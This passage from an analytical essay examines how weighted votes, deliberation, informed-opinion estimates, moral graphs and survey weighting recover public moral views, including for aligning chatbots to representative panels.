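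This is a good argument for combining a wide electorate with unequal votes, as Mulligan recommends in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* (2018). He cites Brexit, the election of Donald Trump and Colombian voters' initial rejection of a peace agreement as reasons to look for alternatives to democracy. He would extend the vote as widely as possible and weight each citizen's vote by competence, as estimated by an algorithm. If the estimates are good, this system keeps whatever evidence less competent voters have, which restricted suffrage would discard.

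Small changes in ability can also make equal votes the best rule again. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three voters are right 55, 60 and 70 percent of the time, and the best rule is to let the most accurate voter decide alone. If the least accurate voter improves from 55 to 65 percent, one vote each becomes the best rule, and the group's accuracy rises from 70 to about 72 percent. Mill's concession about universal education fits this result.

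### What the weights assume

In *The significance of independent decisions*, Nitzan and Paroush state that their result holds only if the group knows its members' abilities, the members want the same thing and vote independently, and nothing favours either option in advance. In their 1982 paper, they consider cases such as a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal and differ only in how well they judge how to reach it.

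People who disagree about assisted dying may not share a goal in that sense. A defender of moral expertise can reply that they all want to do what is right, but this helps only if there is a right answer that some of them find more often than others. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where there may be no correct choice, one could define it as the choice an infinitely large electorate would make by majority. The mathematics still works, but the "expert" is then the person who agrees most often with majority opinion, and an early opponent of slavery in a society that accepted it would have received a negative weight.

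Independence is as doubtful for experts as for other voters, because thirty philosophers from one department may all have accepted the same mistaken argument. Shapley and Grofman propose dividing voters into blocs whose members think alike and weighting each bloc according to its reliability as a whole. A church whose members all follow its teaching would be one such bloc, and its weight would depend on how reliable the teaching is and hardly at all on the number of members.

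### Extra votes for the 40 graduates

The earlier sample of 100 people shows how many extra votes graduates might need. After correction, 24 of 40 graduates and 18 of 60 non-graduates approve of the policy. If each graduate has *v* votes and each non-graduate has one, there are 24*v* + 18 votes for the policy and 16*v* + 42 against it. The policy wins only if *v* is greater than 3.

| Votes for each graduate | Graduates' share of all votes | Approval |
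|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 70% | 51% |
| 6 | 80% | 54% |

Mill's limit allows graduates at most 1.5 votes each, since they would then cast half of all the votes, and the policy still fails. It would pass if graduates had six votes each, as on his 1859 scale, but they would then cast four-fifths of the total. The row for 3.5 votes gives the same 51 percent as the uncorrected sample, because the researchers had included too many graduates, in effect giving each of them 3.5 votes.

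Whether graduates deserve more than three votes each depends on how often graduates and non-graduates are right. If non-graduates are right 60 percent of the time, graduates would have to be right more than 77 percent of the time. If non-graduates are right only 51 percent of the time, 53 percent would be enough for graduates, because a small advantage justifies many more votes when the others are barely better than chance.

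But the answers in the table do not fit either pair of figures. Only 30 percent of non-graduates judged correctly if the policy is right, and only 40 percent of graduates did if it is wrong, so one group did worse than chance either way. With 40 or more people in each group, that would be very unlikely if they judged independently and were usually right. Something the members of a group share, such as their schooling, their income or what they stand to lose, probably influenced their answers. Multiplying the graduates' votes would multiply that influence too, whether or not it made them better judges.

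## Keeping votes equal while improving the judgments

Extra votes raise some people's weight *w* in the formula for weighted approval without changing their answers *a*. Several proposals instead try to improve the answers and keep each person's weight as it is, apart from any correction for an uneven sample. They count everybody once, using the answer each person gives after learning more or thinking harder, or an estimate of that answer.

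With equal votes, nobody has to identify the better moral judges, and a professor who knows more than a bus driver has to persuade him instead of outvoting him. But persuasion can change the result as much as extra votes can. In the earlier example, 42 percent of the population approve of the policy after correction. If a briefing won over another 9 percent of the population, approval would reach 51 percent, the same as if every graduate had 3.5 votes. People can reject what a briefing tells them, whereas they can't stop graduates' extra votes from outweighing theirs, but somebody still decides what the briefing says.

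### Deliberation before an equal vote

In a *deliberative poll*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, spends some days learning about the issues and discussing them, and then answers the questionnaire again. Everyone's answers count equally both times. The second result is an estimate of what the whole public would think if it had the same opportunity to learn and discuss.

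One such poll, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019 and covered immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?* (Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues) reports a sample of 523 registered voters from 47 states and a control group of 844. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how participants received briefing materials vetted by bipartisan experts, talked in small groups with moderators, and questioned panels of competing experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues) explains that the control group answered the same questions before and after the event.

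Of 49 policy proposals, 26 sharply divided the parties at the start, with most Democrats on one side, most Republicans on the other, and at least 15 percent of each party choosing the most extreme answer. By the end of the weekend, the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and 19 of those shifts were statistically significant. NORC's *America in One Room*, an account by the research organisation that recruited the participants, reports that positive feelings towards the other party also rose, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

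The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news explains these changes, but it cannot show which of the briefings, the discussions or the friendly company changed people's minds. Agreement also does not show that people's judgments improved, since two parties can converge on a mistake.

The effects may also fade. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). But according to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants ultimately went back to their old views, although they were more likely to take part in civil society. Fading would matter a great deal if the aim were to change the electorate, but it matters less if the panel's vote is the decision, because a jury's verdict does not become worse when the jurors later forget the evidence.

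The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the issues, the facts and the experts. If both parties check the briefing, they should catch a slant towards either one, but neither has a reason to object to an assumption they share. For example, both might approve a briefing on immigration that described only the effects on Americans. Organisers could test for this by giving two panels briefings from different editors and comparing the votes.

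### Estimating informed opinion

Bringing 500 people to Dallas is expensive, and the rest of the public never gets the briefing. The political scientist Scott Althaus tried to estimate informed opinion from ordinary surveys instead, in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). The method has four steps:

1. Record each respondent's opinion, personal characteristics and score on a quiz about politics.
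2. Use a regression to estimate how opinion varies with the score in each demographic group.
3. Set everyone's score to the maximum and calculate how likely each person would then be to approve.
4. Average these probabilities, keeping each group at its share of the population.

With a knowledge score *K* between 0 and 1, and *D* = 1 for graduates and 0 for others, a simple version of the regression is

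log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*K* + β₂*D* + β₃*KD*,

where *p* is the probability of approving. The last term allows knowledge to affect graduates and non-graduates differently. Real models include many more characteristics. Brennan's "simulated oracle", the fourth of his alternatives to equal voting, would use estimates of this kind to make decisions and not just to study opinion.

Suppose the 100 people in the earlier sample take a quiz, and each either gets full marks or scores zero.

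| Group | Share of population | Approval, everyone | Approval, full marks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 42 of 70 (60%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Non-graduates | 60% | 9 of 30 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Population estimate | 100% | 42% | 56% |

The method estimates that the policy would pass if everyone were well informed. It doesn't give graduates extra votes as a group, because they still have only 40 percent of the say. Within each group, however, the votes are far from equal. The result is the same as if each of the ten well-informed non-graduates had a weight of 6, each well-informed graduate had a weight of 0.8, and everyone else had a weight of zero. The supposed justification for these weights is that the other 20 non-graduates would answer as the ten do if they knew as much.

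Uninformed people might not adopt the opinions of informed people in their group if they learned more. People who follow politics may also have more money, trust institutions more or come from more talkative families, and any of these could affect their opinions directly. A regression can adjust only for the traits that the survey measured. If knowledge accounts for half of the difference between informed and uninformed people in each group, approval under full information is about 49 percent, and the policy fails. It passes only if knowledge accounts for more than about 59 percent of the difference, and the survey alone cannot show whether it does.

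In an experiment reported in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave some respondents a relevant fact, such as that crime in the United States had been falling. Those told this were less likely than the others to want more spending on prisons. Because they were chosen at random, hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. But each experiment of this sort tests only one or two facts, and a prediction about a fully informed public has to cover all the relevant ones at once.

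Somebody also has to choose those facts. A quiz about who controls Congress would pick out different people as informed than a quiz about conditions in prisons, and so give a different estimate. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a general objection to correcting preferences in this way: the preferences themselves don't determine what counts as "full information", so the designer has to bring in a view about what matters. The designer could at least show readers how much depends on that view by publishing the quiz and the estimate that each reasonable alternative quiz would give.

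### Testing public opinion against ethical theories

Well-informed people can still share a prejudice. To filter out such prejudices, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) adapts John Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her judgments about cases and her general principles until they fit together. In the adapted version, policymakers test the public's judgments about cases against several ethical theories. The theories stay fixed, and the outcome is a policy.

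They try the method on the Moral Machine's data about whom a self-driving car should spare, in roughly these steps:

1. *Check that the answers are reliable.* They should come from a cross-section of the public and should not depend on people's mood or the wording of the question. The Moral Machine's respondents chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues accept the data anyway, because traits such as age, sex and income barely affected the answers of the roughly 490,000 people who reported them. Written and pictorial versions of the dilemmas also gave the same results.
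2. *Compare answers with behaviour.* The authors' example is that fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 percent of those who receive the diagnosis do. They regard surveys that conflict with behaviour as a limited basis for policy.
3. *Test what remains against the theories.* A preference gains support from each theory that it fits.
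4. *Turn the result into policy.* Policymakers discard preferences that most reasonable theories reject, however popular they are. Where feasible, citizens' juries discuss the matter before the policymakers do.

The first step seems too lenient because people who seek out dilemmas about car crashes may differ from others of the same age and sex. Similar answers across age groups are reassuring, but they don't rule out this difference.

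For the third step, Savulescu and colleagues consider three moral theories. Their Kantian view follows a German ethics commission on automated driving. Utilitarians maximise well-being, and contractualists ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the accident.

| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare more people | Not by sacrificing uninvolved people | Yes | Yes |
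| Spare women before men | No | No | No |
| Spare the young before the old | No | Yes | Plausibly |

The preference for sparing women fails because all three theories reject it. The theories disagree about age, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for such cases. Policymakers could, however, give more weight to theories that better reflect public opinion. A theory's answer can also depend on disputed facts. Utilitarians would favour non-disabled people only if disability made lives go worse, but many disabled people report high life satisfaction.

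The theories act as voters here, so the boundary problem returns. These three come from European and American philosophy. Adding a Confucian or Catholic theory could change which preferences most theories support. So could counting two versions of utilitarianism separately, just as splitting country C in two changed the earlier average. Savulescu and colleagues consider choosing principles that are widespread in the population, but lean towards theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. They note that philosophers' intuitions also depend on framing, and that relying on those alone would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few".

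### Asking people which values are wiser

Ordinary people can also do the filtering. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, to judge one another's values. The project was meant to guide chatbots, and OpenAI gave it a grant, according to an early report, *OpenAI x DFT*.

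Each participant chose one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. The procedure then went as follows:

1. GPT-4, a language model, interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should pay attention to in its reply. If she began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices in her own life or about people she admired.
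2. It wrote the result on a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl find people with more experience of life to talk to. After the researchers removed duplicates, 85 values remained.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what mattered in the old one or balanced it against something else.
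4. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew a link from the old value to the new one. There were 100 links in the finished *moral graph*.

To find the winning values, they used PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Roughly, a value's score is

a fixed amount + *d* × (the sum of the scores passed on by values that link to it),

where each value divides its score equally among its outgoing links and *d* is usually 0.85. Suppose one link goes from B to A and another from A to D. A and D have one link each, so they tie if only direct support counts. With a fixed amount of 1, however, B scores 1, A scores 1.85 and D scores about 2.57. D benefits from the judgment that A is wiser than B, although nobody compared D with B. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to asking everyone to recommend the best person they know for a job and then following the chain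 of recommendations.

This lets expertise count without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. In the abortion case, the researchers identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. It appeared in about 13 of the 60 conversations (22 percent), so this is little more than an interesting example.

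About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value had a fair position after seeing one neighbouring value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. About 75 percent said they had gained respect for other participants. These are good results for a topic like abortion, although approving of a value's place in a graph is easier than accepting a decision one thinks is wrong.

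The votes were equal, but other parts of the procedure gave some judgments more influence. The 500 participants were a representative sample, but the software showed people the stories closest to their own values, so those who judged a particular link were not. Participants saw three stories each and made at most 1,500 judgments, an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 links. GPT-4 also acted like the briefers in a deliberative poll, because it was told to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They also found only one small cycle in the graph, which could mean that Americans agree about wisdom or that GPT-4's stories consistently favored one direction. Also writing each story in reverse, and seeing how many people accepted that version, would help show which explanation is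 right.

The next step was to train a chatbot on such a graph. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, members of the team estimated that a trained model and a paper would take four to six months. In 2025 the three authors co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* with a larger group. The paper argues for structured descriptions of values in markets and government as well as in AI. It still uses the 2024 trial as its example, describes the wider approach as "still mostly theoretical", and leaves open whether the method would work with larger and more diverse populations.

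### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an extreme form of idealisation for a superintelligent AI. The AI would act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. It would work out what people would wish for after such changes and act where those wishes agreed. Althaus's method changes only what people know, whereas Yudkowsky's also changes how they reason and what they are like.

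Coherent extrapolated volition does not quite keep votes equal. Baum notes that Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would therefore need to compare how strongly different people feel, which raises the same problems as comparing their stakes.

Baum also objects that reflection can make people's views worse. The philosopher David Benatar concluded, after careful thought, that having children is wrong because bringing people into existence harms them without benefiting them in a way that counts as good. If everyone followed this view, humanity would die out. Benatar presumably didn't want that before he studied the question, and Baum thinks Benatar's earlier view was better.

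Benatar would disagree, and Baum needs some standard other than reflection to say that Benatar is wrong. Defenders of extrapolation also need such a standard to claim that it improves people's values rather than just changing them. One philosopher would have little effect on a vote of all humanity, so the objection is serious only if reflection would lead many people to terrible values. Baum says that whether it would is an empirical question that may not yet have an answer.

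The designers would also have to decide how people reflect, for how long, and what to do with any contradictions that remain. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to imagine people who had grown up together, because living with others encourages kindness. Baum replies that groups also conform and favour their own members, and that people working mostly alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Klingefjord and colleagues add that outsiders would have trouble checking the AI's conclusions about what people would have wanted, whereas anyone can trace a link in a moral graph back to the people who supported it.

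### Which procedures people accept

People who disagree about abortion might still agree on how to settle the question. In 2022, researchers asked roughly 1,000 American online workers, a non-representative sample, to rate seven descriptions of good social policy. On average, respondents agreed that it comes from democratic representatives, long thought and debate between well-meaning experts who disagree. They also agreed that it maximises happiness and has most people's consent. They were closer to neutral about policy made by a team of world-class experts and policy that their friends and family agree with. Democracy was the most popular choice.

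The researchers then asked respondents to imagine that a future society of brilliant, educated and well-meaning people used each procedure and reached the opposite of the respondent's own view. Average agreement fell but stayed positive. When the imagined verdict was about abortion, agreement fell further, though it stayed positive for everything except the views of friends and family.

Other answers suggest that reflection would not easily change people's minds. More than 80 percent of respondents thought they were unlikely to change a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who did not think early abortion was immoral said they would keep that view even if strong evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. If they are right about themselves, better information would do little to change their votes on some moral questions.

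Support for these procedures may also be weaker than it appears. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and most of these respondents expected the procedures to reach conclusions somewhat closer to their own views. Those who expected this more strongly also tended to approve more, although the correlations were all below 0.5. It is easy to accept a hypothetical verdict on abortion, and the survey cannot show how many respondents would accept a real one.

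## How well weighting recovers a population's moral views

Researchers can easily check corrective weights on survey questions about facts, such as whether people voted or were vaccinated, by comparing the weighted results with official figures. No such figures exist for most moral opinions, so the evidence comes partly from factual questions, which show how much error weights usually remove, and partly from different samples that answered the same moral questions.

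### Pew's test with 24 known answers

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested weights on online panels that people had chosen to join. In 2016 their organisation, the Pew Research Center, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans on each of three companies' panels. Twenty-four of the questions, on matters such as voting, volunteering, smoking and home ownership, had reference answers from high-quality government surveys. They measured error as the gap between a panel's result and the reference answer.

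| Characteristics used for weighting | Average error, all 24 questions | Average error, political engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | 22.3 points |
| Age, sex, race, education, region | 7.6 points | 19.4 points |
| The same, plus party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical faith | 6.2 points | 10.6 points |

Demographic weights removed only about a tenth of the average error. The best of all the procedures left 6.0 points, so it removed about 30 percent. (The companies had already filled demographic quotas, which left the demographic weights less to correct than they would have in a raw sample.)

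More elaborate statistical methods improved on plain raking by at most 0.3 points, although Mercer and colleagues did not try multilevel regression with post-stratification. Larger samples didn't help much either. With raking on the full set of characteristics, going from 2,000 respondents to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3, so the smaller margin of error did not mean the estimates were more accurate.

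Without weights, half of the questions had errors below 4 points, but the panels misjudged the share of people who had volunteered in the past year by 29 points. People who join survey panels are apparently also more likely to volunteer, and differences in age and education do not account for this. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) compared an online panel with Pew's 2022 reference survey and still found differences in volunteering and party affiliation after demographic weighting. This is a bad sign for surveys of moral views, because willingness to volunteer is probably more closely related to a person's moral outlook than home ownership is.

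The choice of weighting characteristics can also change which side of a political question has a majority. With demographic weights, 51 percent of Pew's respondents supported the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Adding the political characteristics lowered this to 46 percent. No government survey could be used to check which figure was closer to the truth. The lower figure is more believable because online panels are known to contain too many Democrats, but even the target for party affiliation came from other surveys.

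How much weighting helps depends on the sample, the characteristics available for weighting, and the question, so Pew's figures don't apply to every survey. Google (2019) checked its own survey product against benchmarks and found errors similar to Pew's, but weighting reduced them by only 10 percent, compared with 24 percent for Pew by Google's calculation.

### Huge surveys of vaccination

In 2021, American health officials' vaccination counts gave researchers an unusually good way to test the accuracy of surveys about vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

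| Survey | Typical number of respondents | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

To explain this, Bradley and colleagues use a formula for the error of an unweighted average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ measures how much people's answers vary. For a yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5 when the population is evenly split. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people respond and how they answer. Random sampling with full response keeps ρ very close to zero.

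Suppose 250,000 of 250 million adults respond, half the population is vaccinated, and ρ is 0.01. The square root is about 31.6, so the error is 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5, or about 16 points. A random sample of 10 people would typically be off by the same amount. In this example, a correlation of 0.01 means that vaccinated people are about 1.9 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. Bradley and colleagues estimate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Kish's formula for effective sample size would not reflect this error, because it measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, not bias.

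Better weights would have helped the Facebook survey somewhat. It did not weight by education or race, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points even after weighting. But the Census survey weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, two of the few characteristics in the Facebook survey's weights. It overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Recruitment therefore seems to explain much more of the difference than weighting does. Ipsos had recruited the Axios–Ipsos panel from a random sample of postal addresses, and it gave internet access and tablets to members who had none at home.

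Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure, so a smaller sample did not ensure accuracy.

The same surveys also asked about attitudes, for which there was no official count. At the end of March 2021, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness to be vaccinated were on average 8.5 percentage points lower than the Census survey's. At least one of the surveys must have been wrong, but no one could tell which from the answers alone. Researchers who study moral views usually have no official count to check their estimates against either.

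### Fake respondents

Weights can magnify the influence of people who lie about who they are, and of programs that fill in questionnaires for money. Suppose five automated respondents join the earlier sample of 100 people, claim to be non-graduates and approve of the policy. The unweighted result rises from 51 to about 53 percent. Approval among apparent non-graduates rises to 14 of 35, or 40 percent, which raises the weighted result from 42 to 48 percent. The automated respondents have about two and a half times as much effect on the weighted result because they claim to belong to the group that the weights scale up. Someone trying to distort a weighted survey would therefore have the most effect by imitating the people it has most trouble reaching.

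Weighting can't detect fake respondents because it relies on the characteristics they report. Fake respondents may even make the sample look more representative. Researchers have to verify that respondents are real before they calculate weights.

### Two samples on the moral status of AI

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI systems could have minds and deserve moral concern. In late 2024 it gave the same questionnaire to two samples. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other panels with 1,510 recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a website where researchers pay volunteers to take part in studies.

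The Prolific sample matched the population well in age and sex, but its members were more educated and more liberal. Thirty-six percent were non-religious, compared with 22 percent of the Ipsos sample, and 64 percent had talked to a robot or an AI, compared with 29 percent. After the researchers weighted both samples to census figures, answers still differed significantly on 82 percent of the items. Some of those differences may be small, since even small differences can be statistically significant in samples of this size. Others would matter to a legislator. For example, 66 percent of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57 percent of the Prolific sample.

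Pauketat and colleagues then used a method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to estimate how much of each gap came from differences in who was in the samples. The method estimates roughly how far apart the two averages would be if people with the same traits gave the same answers in both samples. The traits included age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. On an index of moral concern for AI, the Ipsos average was 2.94 and the Prolific average 2.51. The measured traits accounted for 4.3 percent of this gap, or about 0.02, and the other 95.7 percent came from something the model did not include.

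On four of the six indices in the analysis, the traits predicted the opposite of the observed difference between the samples. Prolific's members attributed less mind to AI than the Ipsos sample did, by about 5 points, although their traits predicted that they would attribute more. Adjusting for those traits would widen the gap to about 7 points. If the Ipsos result is closer to the truth, the adjustment would make the estimate worse, which is the problem that Little and Vartivarian describe.

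That proviso matters because the Ipsos sample also came from panels that people had joined, and nobody knows what the whole country thinks about sentient AI. Ipsos matched the census on more traits and is the better guess. The researchers weighted the Prolific answers only by age, sex and race, but weighted the Ipsos answers by region, education and income too. The 9-point gap on the ban therefore doesn't show what the fullest possible weighting would achieve, though the decomposition suggests it would achieve little. I think the comparison is good evidence that two samples can look alike demographically and differ on a moral question, but weaker evidence about which sample to believe.

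### The Moral Machine's visitors

The Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, collected far more moral judgments than any ordinary survey could. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors had chosen to take part, and most were young men who had been to college.

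After 13 dilemmas, 492,921 visitors completed an optional survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues split them by age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. Each trait changed the strength of some preferences, but none reversed any of them. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, but women's preference was stronger.

The paper's supplementary information describes a test with American census data:

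1. The researchers divided American survey-takers into 300 cells, by six levels of age, two of gender, five of income and five of education.
2. They found respondents in 280 of the cells. The empty ones held less than 4 percent of the population, and the researchers left them out.
3. They post-stratified the answers on the remaining cells.

Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. The strongest preferences kept their order and almost their exact size.

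This result is reassuring about age, gender, income and education, but it adds little to the subgroup results, because if every group in the data leans the same way, any weighted average of them must too. Neither result covers people who would never visit such a website. As Awad and colleagues acknowledge, reweighting by sex assumes that women who took the test resemble women who did not.

The possible error is large. In dilemmas about age, visitors spared the younger group roughly three-quarters of the time. If most non-visitors had no preference about age, the population's preference would be close to zero, because visitors are a tiny part of humanity. The census test would still have given the same result. Some evidence counts against this possibility. Countries that are culturally further from the United States, according to the World Values Survey, also tended to differ more from it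 in the Moral Machine, with a correlation of 0.49. So the answers reflect something about each country. But if the site attracted the same unusual kind of person everywhere, the data could still show these differences between countries while every country's average was wrong.

Awad and colleagues also argue that their visitors resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in self-driving cars and likely to buy them first. This argument makes the sample more representative by changing the target population. Early buyers may be the right population for predicting early sales, but a crash can also kill pedestrians who have no interest in the technology. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

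### When another question gets another answer

A misleading question can distort results even when the sample is perfectly representative. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray challenged the Moral Machine's results by asking about general policies instead of particular crashes. One question asked whether self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people, kill elderly people and save children, or treat their lives equally. About 80 percent chose equal treatment, and equality was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people.

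The Moral Machine had offered no such option, so visitors who thought that age shouldn't matter could ignore it when choosing but could not state that view.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object to the wording because the first two options mention killing but the third does not. The third could just as accurately have been worded as the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray used wording between these extremes in a second study, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

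The reply also presents unpublished answers from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, some visitors saw a slider for each preference and could set it to the midpoint to express equality. Answers from 585,531 users still showed strong preferences for sparing the young and sparing more people. The most common position for sex and fitness was equality, which fits the weak preferences in the crash decisions. This evidence is useful, but each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on her earlier choices, which probably made the slider answers agree with the crash decisions more than they otherwise would have.

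Social status was the exception. In the crashes, people tended to spare executives over homeless people, but the most common answer on the sliders was to treat the two equally. Both sets of answers came from users of the same website, so a difference between samples cannot easily explain the conflict. The crash decisions may have revealed a bias that people would reject on reflection, or the slider may have encouraged them to give a respectable answer.

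Weighting cannot settle which of a person's answers to use when they differ between wordings, because weights change only how much each person's answer counts. If 80 percent of every group choose equality under one wording and 60 percent of every group do under another, the weighted results are 80 and 60 percent whatever the weights. Someone has to decide whether a policy should follow what people choose in particular cases or what they endorse as a rule. Baum calls this kind of decision measurement.

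### Training a chatbot on a representative panel

The lottery weights that Sana and colleagues proposed in February 2026 apply the same method to AI training. Their data came from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies. Unlike most such datasets, it records the raters' demographic traits. Sana and colleagues turned the scores of 1,394 raters into 57,750 comparisons, each showing which of two replies a rater preferred.

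The target population was American adults. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and used a computer to design a lottery over panels that met them. The lottery made the lowest chance any candidate had of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

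The researchers then trained language models in two ways. The *hard panel* scheme draws one panel from the lottery and discards everybody else's answers. The *soft panel* scheme keeps everybody's answers and weights each rater by her chance of being on a panel. It uses that chance, not its inverse, because the lottery corrects the uneven pool instead of creating it. Both schemes give a rater the same total influence whether she made ten comparisons or a hundred.

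The two schemes pursue the same goal on average. Let Lᵢ measure how badly a model fits rater *i*'s preferences. Training on a panel tries to minimise the average of Lᵢ over its 145 members. Since rater *i* is on the panel with probability πᵢ, the average of this quantity over all the panels the lottery might draw is

(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / 145,

where *n* is 1,394. The probabilities add up to 145, so this is exactly the weighted average that the soft scheme minimises.

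For the test, Sana and colleagues used the 75-clause constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. In that project, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. GPT-5.2, a language model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. Five versions of Llama, an openly available language model, answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question by how well they followed the clause. It ranked each set five times, with the answers in random order.

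The model trained on the hard panel beat the one trained on all raters without weights in 61.8 percent of comparisons, and the soft panel's model beat it in 52.0 percent. The table gives each model's average score, from 0 if it always came last to 4 if it always came first. The last column follows from the number of training steps, which was the same for all four trained models.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average score | Passes through the data |
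|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 | About 20 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 | About 12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 | About 2 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.49 | 0 |

The large gap between the hard and soft panels is hard to explain by representativeness alone, because their objectives agree on average. Luck is possibly one reason, since the researchers drew a single panel, and its members may agree with the constitution more than most panels would. The confidence intervals, such as 50.6 to 53.4 percent for the soft panel, reflect chance in the test rankings but not in the drawing of the panel. The models finished in the same order at all three sizes of Llama, but another panel might have produced a different result.

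Repetition is another possible reason. The models ranked in almost exactly the order of how many times they had gone through their data, and a model trained on the same 5,737 comparisons 20 times may learn to write better replies regardless of who made the comparisons. To check a related explanation, Sana and colleagues retrained the two models with small datasets for fewer steps, so that training changed them about as much as it changed the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the hard panel's model still went through its data about 12 times. A better control would have been a model trained on data from 145 raters picked at random, without quotas, but none of the five models was trained this way.

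The soft panel is therefore the fairer test of weighting, and its advantage is small, at 52 wins to 48. Some of that advantage may not come from the demographic weights. The soft panel also gave each rater a fixed total weight, whereas the unweighted model counted every comparison equally and so gave more influence to people who made more of them.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. A British widow could fill a quota place meant for an American widow, on the assumption that the two have similar values. Sana and colleagues accepted this because there were too few American raters to fill a panel of that size. Yet on a test of American values, this panel's model beat the one trained on PRISM's US-representative subset in 57.6 percent of comparisons, which complicates their interpretation. Either nationality matters little for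 these preferences, or the test scores depend on something besides closeness to American opinion.

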